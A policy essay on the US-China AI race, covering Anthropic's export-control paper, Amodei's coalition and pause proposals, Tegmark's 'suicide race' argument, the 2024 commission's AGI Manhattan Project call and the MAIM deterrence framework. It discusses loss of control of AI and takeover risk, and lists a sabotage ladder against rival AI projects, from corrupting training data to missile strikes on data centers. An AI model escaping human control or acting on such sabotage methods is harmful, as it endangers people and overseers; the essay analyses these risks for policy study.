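Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, describes two possible futures for America's lead over China in AI. In the first, Washington tightens export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and pulling away. In the second, Washington does not tighten them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic warns that the second future would be a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race", in which companies rush out models without enough testing and governments hesitate to regulate them.

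Anthropic also calls an overwhelming American advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression". The paper gives no argument for this, but a government that expects to lose a war has little reason to start one for gain. A lead should therefore discourage opportunistic attacks, though it does less to discourage preventive ones.

The paper is inconsistent about how final the outcome would be. Anthropic says the contest has no finish line. If so, China can recover lost ground and has less reason to gamble on war. But Anthropic also expects the advantage to compound, as better AI helps to build better AI, and urges Washington to lock it in while it can. A Chinese strategist could read those passages as a reason to act soon.

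Amodei restated the coalition plan in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He thought an army three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Coalition members would share chips, coordinate safety rules, and defend each other with AI-powered drones and cyber defenses. Such an alliance can protect its weaker members, but it can also draw all of them into a war that begins with one of them. Amodei did not discuss how the coalition would keep such a war limited.

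By September he had become alarmed at how fast AI was improving. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. His view of China had not softened. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). He still wanted Washington to withhold chips, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. An American slowdown would shrink the country's lead unless Chinese companies slowed down too, and withholding chips would slow them without their consent.

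On December 6 Amodei wrote that the United States should pause AI development only if China did the same. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he wanted any pause to be global and verifiable. He thought the chances that China would agree were "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). In January he had not seen how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop, so he has become more willing to seek an agreement, though not much more hopeful of getting one. His account of war has changed less. He has added a doubt about nuclear deterrence and a plan for mutual defense, but neither the June essay nor Anthropic's May paper discusses an attack by a rival that is about to lose.

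### Tegmark's case that nobody can win

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied to Amodei's first essay the month it appeared. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he agreed that AGI might arrive soon but argued that the entente strategy would lead to disaster even if the democracies won the race.

Tegmark's main premise is that companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He thought most safety training taught models only to avoid saying bad things, and compared it to teaching a Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other software, and research on controlling such combinations had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He argued that a company with a plan would have no reason to keep it secret, because it would rather let a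 rival build a controlled AGI first than risk losing the planet to an uncontrolled one.

Tegmark continued that if the West tries to win, China will too, and both will neglect safety. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in this "suicide race" both lose if either crosses the finish line, because a coalition cannot threaten its enemies or reward its friends with an AI it does not control.

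Tegmark proposed that countries build "tool AI" instead, meaning controllable systems for specific purposes, such as diagnosing disease or driving cars. Each government would set safety standards, as it does for drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its makers could give a numerical guarantee of safety. He compared this to the limit for nuclear reactors, which he gave as a 0.0001% chance of a meltdown per year. He expected the United States and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest and then press the rest of the world to follow.

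If a rival will race anyway, whether a country should race too depends partly on how much racing raises the chance of losing control of AI. Suppose, with invented values, that winning with AI under control is worth 1, living under a victorious rival is worth 0.2, and a loss of control is worth 0. If the rival builds AGI alone and with some care, it might have a 30% chance of losing control, so staying out is worth 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If both race with an even chance of winning, the average value is 0.6 if the winner keeps control. With a 50% chance of losing control, racing is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the country should race. If haste raises that chance above about 77%, it should stay out.

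Tegmark's post implies a risk in the higher range, while Amodei's writings imply a much lower one. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that people who predict an inevitable AI takeover mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. In his experience, neat theories about how AI will behave often turn out wrong, and models pick up a variety of humanlike personalities in training instead of pursuing one goal at any cost. He still thought there was a real danger that some unpredictable model would be persistent and destructive.

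One reader of Tegmark's post suspected that Amodei considered permanent authoritarian rule far more likely than a loss of control. The case for racing also depends on how bad that rule would be. If living under a victorious rival is worth 0 in the example, racing is better at any risk short of certainty. But if China would really stay out of the race and mutual restraint is worth 0.6, restraint is better than racing at either level of risk. Amodei's call for a slower pace and a verified pause has brought him closer to Tegmark on both the danger and the remedy, but he will not give up the lead first.

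Tegmark's alternative addresses loss of control more than war. He classes today's military AI as tool AI because commanders want to keep control of it, so his rules would still allow competition in drones and cyber weapons. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find and combine software weaknesses by itself. It might qualify as a tool under Tegmark's rules, yet Anthropic believes China could have used such a model to break into critical American infrastructure.

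### Dividing the world into blocs

Other critics object that the plan would split the world in two. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* made this objection to the June proposal. The News International reported that China's Foreign Ministry called Amodei's September warning fearmongering a few days before Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI.

Amodei thinks the division already exists, and wrote in 2024 that the world seemed to be heading for a second Cold War. In June 2026 he stressed that the coalition's members would keep full authority over their own affairs, and that countries that are not natural allies could join by meeting its standards. He added that ideally the whole world would join.

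That is a reasonable answer for countries that have not chosen a side, but it offers little to the Chinese Communist Party. Coalition members would have to reject AI-powered repression, which Amodei accuses the Party of practicing. In January he also wanted democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and raised the possibility that people could no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. Aschenbrenner would at least have promised not to interfere in China's affairs. Party leaders have more reason to take risks to avoid these peace terms if they expect to lose power under them.

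The two Cold War blocs avoided fighting each other directly for four decades, but each had a nuclear deterrent that the other respected, and Amodei doubts that such deterrents will last.

### Do export controls make war less likely?

Amodei has called withholding chips perhaps the most important single action democracies can take. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it also benefits commercially from measures that hold them back. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI developers use "the pretense of an AI arms race" to discard safety standards inherited from the nuclear age. Amodei's June proposal fits that account poorly, since he asked for mandatory testing and for government power to block unsafe models, including Anthropic's.

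The American advantage is much larger in chips than in finished models. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chip company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead, but called such estimates uncertain. That lead would have to grow considerably to reach 12 to 24 months.

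Anthropic blames the difference on gaps in enforcement. Smugglers take chips into China, and American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Chinese companies also use fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models and train their own models on them, which is called distillation. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to cover remote use too, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

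According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Commerce Department has since begun requiring a license for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely. The rule could lengthen the lead, but it is too recent to have shown any effect.

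A longer lead would reduce the pressure to skip tests, and it might make Chinese commanders less confident that an attack would succeed. Anthropic also expects a large lead to make China more willing to cooperate on safety. But the two governments agreed to hold talks on superintelligence in September 2026, when the lead was still probably a matter of months. A large lead was therefore not necessary to start talks, though it may help to win concessions.

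People who fear the opposite effect can point to the summer of 1941, when the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japanese leaders had reserves for about two years at most and chose to attack before they ran short. Chip controls are milder, because a country that cannot buy new chips can still use the ones it has, while a navy without oil stops. China can also expand its own chip industry. It is somewhat reassuring that, since Washington imposed sweeping controls in October 2022, China has retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and has not used force. Chinese leaders also have a reason to wait if they expect, as Amodei does, that China will eventually make enough chips of its own. They might react differently if they came to share his belief that the next few years will be decisive.

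Some researchers want the United States to depend less on keeping a lead in AI. RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025) warns that the risk of conflict could rise if either the United States or China achieves AGI, though AGI could also give both a reason to cooperate. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare for AGI without trying to win the race or slow it. They would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. If China could distinguish such preparations from an effort to outclass it, it would have less to fear from them.

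### The stakes over Taiwan

Export controls also change what each side would lose in a war over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. As long as Chinese companies can buy those chips, a war would deprive both countries of them. Strict controls leave China with much less of this supply to lose, while the coalition's lead still depends on factories within range of Chinese missiles. A blockade would slow the growth of American AI even if China never captured the factories, and that might tempt Chinese leaders who feared falling behind for good.

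Beijing has strong reasons to resist the temptation. A blockade of Taiwan would not end the American lead at once, because American data centers would keep running on the chips they already had. An invasion would probably not give China a working chip industry either, because Taiwan's factories rely on foreign machines, parts and engineers. The economic damage and the danger of war with the United States would be enormous. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI race, and its leaders could decide whether to act on it for reasons unrelated to chips.

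Amodei thinks AI-powered drones would help Taiwan defend itself. Anthropic names the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC among the companies that created the democracies' lead, but does not consider how a blockade would affect that lead. The 2021 commission wanted to revive chip production in the United States, which would make Taiwan's factories a less valuable target. Taiwan's leaders might worry that domestic production would also give Americans less reason to defend the island.

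## The November 2024 call for an AI Manhattan Project, and the threat of sabotage

A month after Amodei's first essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to put the government itself into the AI race. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report each year on how economic ties with China affect American security. It is separate from the AI commission of 2021 and covers subjects from batteries to unsafe consumer goods. All twelve members approved the 2024 report, which they sent to Congress on November 19 with 32 recommendations. The first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

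The commission proposed that Congress fund broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority levels for defense orders. A company must fill DX orders before any lower-priority work, so a chipmaker short of capacity would have to serve the AGI program before its commercial customers and most of the armed forces.

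The recommendation set no budget or deadline. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the United States had to be the "first mover" and work through contracts with AI companies, but that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". The proposal was less drastic than its name suggests, because it would mostly have paid private companies to go faster, whereas the army ran the Manhattan Project in the 1940s and built whole towns for it.

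### The evidence for a Chinese race to AGI

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended the proposal in public. He argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, and said that China was "racing towards AGI". He had helped lead the commission's February 2024 hearing on emerging technologies, according to testimony published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

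History supports his point about first movers, but moving first does not always make a country safer. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made its large fleet of older ships obsolete and gave Germany a chance to compete on more equal terms. Britain stayed ahead at great expense, and the rivalry helped worsen relations with Germany before the First World War.

The journalist Garrison Lovely attacked Helberg's other claim on the day the report came out. He found that its almost 800 pages mentioned AGI only where the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended racing to build it. The report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), supports his criticism. It surveys Chinese chips, cloud computing, AI models, data and military uses of AI at length, but its discussion of AI offers no evidence that China was trying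 to build AGI.

Lovely also pointed to China's 2017 AI plan, which aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its target was an AI industry worth a trillion yuan, which looked to him like ordinary industrial policy. He compared the commission's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens.

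A seven-year-old industrial plan is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and Lovely did not claim to have shown that China wasn't racing. But the commission was asking for a crash program, so it was up to the commission to show that China was racing.

He also found technical mistakes. The chapter refers to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and calls the company OpenAI "a closed model". Its definition of AGI is a more serious problem because it combines two standards. Systems "as good as or better than" people fit the usual meaning of AGI, while systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task" are close to superintelligence. Chinese leaders might tolerate an American program to match human workers but see a program to outdo everyone at everything as a threat to their survival.

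### What the commission knew about escalation

The commissioners acknowledged the danger of war. They reported that experts in both countries thought AI could speed up a crisis by encouraging hasty military decisions, and that each side might corrupt the data the other's systems relied on. They also believed that Xi Jinping's concentration of power had raised the risk of miscalculation. They thought it unlikely that anyone could now talk him out of a step that risked a catastrophic conflict.

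If they were right about Xi, they had good reason to ask how he would respond to an American program openly "racing to" AGI. They don't address this question in the recommendation or in the chapter's closing discussion.

Judging by the history the chapter recounts, China would probably answer an American crash program with its own. In 2017, when a Google program beat China's best player at the board game Go, Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", and the government published its AI plan two months later. The chapter traces China's national technology programs partly to a fear of domination by more advanced foreign powers. One of these programs, Project 596, produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964. In 2021, China told the United Nations that countries should not use AI to "seek absolute military advantage", though it reserved the right to use AI for national defense.

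### How well the Manhattan Project comparison fits

The Washington Times (2024) described the commission's model as a "secret World War II-era crash project". Secrecy would be much harder this time because Congress would debate the funding, and satellites can photograph large data centers and the power plants that supply them.

China in 2024 was also a much closer competitor than Germany had been during the Manhattan Project. American scientists feared a German bomb, but Germany never got a nuclear reactor working, and by late 1944 Allied investigators had learned how little progress it had made. The commission's chapter cites industry insiders who put Chinese companies at least a year behind in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman, who said at least two years. The lead the Manhattan Project gave the United States lasted only until 1949, when the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the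 project, tested its own bomb.

President Trump also invoked the urgency of the Manhattan Project in November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-driven research. Like the commission's proposal, the mission is meant to include private companies, but its stated aim is faster scientific discovery, not AGI. An executive order also cannot supply the multiyear funding that the commission wanted from Congress. China has less reason to fear this program, although some of the research could have military uses.

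The commission's Manhattan Project analogy also extends to sabotage, though the commission may not have intended this. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at the Vemork plant, which made the heavy water that German scientists wanted for a reactor, and American bombers attacked the plant that November. The German program was far weaker than the Allies feared. Because the Allies were already fighting Germany, they did not have to worry that sabotage would start a war.

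### Why a bid for dominance might invite attack

The main strategic reply to the commission was *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, of the 2021 commission; and Alexandr Wang, who had placed the "AI War" advertisement two months earlier. They treat the Manhattan Project proposal as a bid for a "strategic monopoly", their term for a decisive advantage. They imagine the government gathering chips and top researchers at a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily observe and missiles could easily hit. The commission had proposed contracts with companies rather than a compound, so this part of their criticism applies more to the name "Manhattan Project" than to the text of the proposal.

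Their central argument is that China would be in danger whether the American project succeeded or failed, wherever the work took place. If it succeeded, the United States could dictate terms to China. If the Americans lost control of their AI, it could kill people everywhere, including in China. Beijing would therefore try to stop the project before it finished.

The possibility of an accident makes the commitment problem described earlier harder to solve. An American promise to treat China generously would not protect China from an uncontrolled AI, even if Chinese leaders believed the promise. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people let AI systems take over AI research at full speed. They recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.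 They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more to avoid losing.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the superpowers are already in a standoff, because each can sabotage the other's AI projects and would do so if it felt sufficiently threatened. It calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

### From espionage to missile strikes

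The authors expect a government to begin with the least violent methods and escalate only if they fail:

1. Spies find out what a rival is building, for example by hacking researchers' phones or workplace messages.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the project by corrupting training data, altering the model or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks delete code or disable a data center's cooling and power.
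4. Missiles or other weapons hit data centers or the power plants that supply them.
5. The attacker strikes many data centers at once or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. Large training runs are unpredictable and often go wrong by themselves, so a victim might never know that someone had interfered.

Secret sabotage can be mistaken for an ordinary failure, which makes it less likely to provoke retaliation but also makes it a poor deterrent. A government that blames its own engineers for a failed training run learns nothing about its rival's resolve. A government that expects sabotage may also blame an ordinary bug on its rival and retaliate.

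### Keeping projects visible and vulnerable

For the standoff to last, each side must see what the other is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to provide much of this information, but they also want inspections. An AI system might one day check a data center's code on site and report only whether it complied with an agreement, without revealing secrets. Inspections would also help governments tell a dangerous project from a data center that merely runs chatbots.

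Each side must also remain open to attack. The precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that neither could hope to escape retaliation. The paper proposes a similar understanding against fortifying data centers. It also recommends that governments explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and that they build large data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

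This advice conflicts with Aschenbrenner's emphasis on keeping out Chinese spies. The authors would protect AI companies against terrorists but not against a superpower. They think protection against a superpower would take years, make an attack more likely, and drive away the Chinese citizens who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

In the preventive-war example, protecting the leader's clusters removed the rival's reason to attack, but this is true only once the protection is finished. The authors estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. The rival could attack at any point before completion, so building strong defenses may be dangerous.

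### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Nuclear deterrence lets both sides wait, since either can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, sabotage has to come before the rival's AI is ready, so a government that waits too long may lose its chance. Leaders therefore face a deadline, which is bad for crisis stability.

*Against racing to AGI*, a paper published in July 2025, counts deterrence among the promising alternatives to a race, since mutual threats would slow both sides down. However, it doubts that deterrence could stop progress permanently and warns that it could lead to military escalation. The danger would be greatest if AI projects became so resistant to hacking and other sabotage that only missile strikes could stop them.

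An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a trailing state values stopping its rival's project at 1 and a war at −4. A cyberattack with a 60% chance of stopping the project and a 5% chance of causing a war is then worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to that state. It would carry out the attack, and the leading state knows this.

Now suppose better security cuts the cyberattack's chance of success to 10%, so that it is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. A missile strike has a 90% chance of success but a 30% chance of causing a war, so it is worth 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3. The state does neither, and its threats are empty. But if the state is more frightened, and stopping the project is worth 1.5 to it, the missile strike is worth 1.35 − 1.2 = 0.15. The cyberattack still isn't worthwhile, so the state launches missiles without trying a cyberattack first. The leader cannot easily tell how frightened the rival state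 is.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this problem and want governments to develop more ways to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so that they never have to choose between launching missiles and backing down. This could keep the threat believable with less violence. But each side would have to maintain hidden access to the other's data centers and power systems, and a government that discovered such access in a crisis might take it for the start of a larger attack.

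The hardest question is which projects deserve sabotage. The authors list setting thresholds for escalation among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and companies use the same data centers to serve customers and train new models. If one side sees its project as a commercial product while its rival sees a bid for dominance, the threat of sabotage may not deter it, because it doesn't realize it has passed the threshold.

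The history of nuclear programs gives mixed evidence about sabotage. The United States seriously considered crippling China's program in the early 1960s but did not act, and China built a bomb. In Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand uranium centrifuges around 2010 without causing a war. Iran replaced them and expanded its program, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Sabotage can delay a program, but the attacker may have to attack again with more force. Unlike Iran, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

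The authors do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that fear of sabotage will push governments to accept inspections, and that growing wealth from AI will improve relations. The two sides might then develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision, accepting very little risk and agreeing to share the benefits.

### Schmidt's change of view and the limits of competition

In 2021 Schmidt worried mainly that China would overtake the United States, but by 2025 he also worried about what China would do if the United States got too far ahead. He and his co-authors quote a warning that "superiority is not synonymous with security", a point the 2021 commission had largely left out when it argued for an American lead.

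He still favored competition. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the United States build more drones, bring AI carefully into military command, and make it easier for foreign AI scientists to immigrate. Its most urgent advice is to make advanced chips at home, because a blockade or invasion of Taiwan could end the West's advantage in AI. The 2021 commission had wanted much the same. The authors also support export controls, but emphasize keeping chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. They hope China will guard its chips for the same reason, much as Washington wants Russia to keep track of its uranium.

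Some of these measures would strengthen the United States without threatening China's survival. A chip factory in Arizona, for example, doesn't endanger Chinese missiles. But such measures can be hard to classify, because the factory's chips could also be used to train a superintelligence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the West should stay "at the forefront" of AI, but it also says that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage". Its chapter on deterrence does not specify how large a disadvantage they would tolerate. A lead of a few months might pass as ordinary competition, while the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants could look to Beijing like the bid for dominance that the paper predicts it would sabotage.
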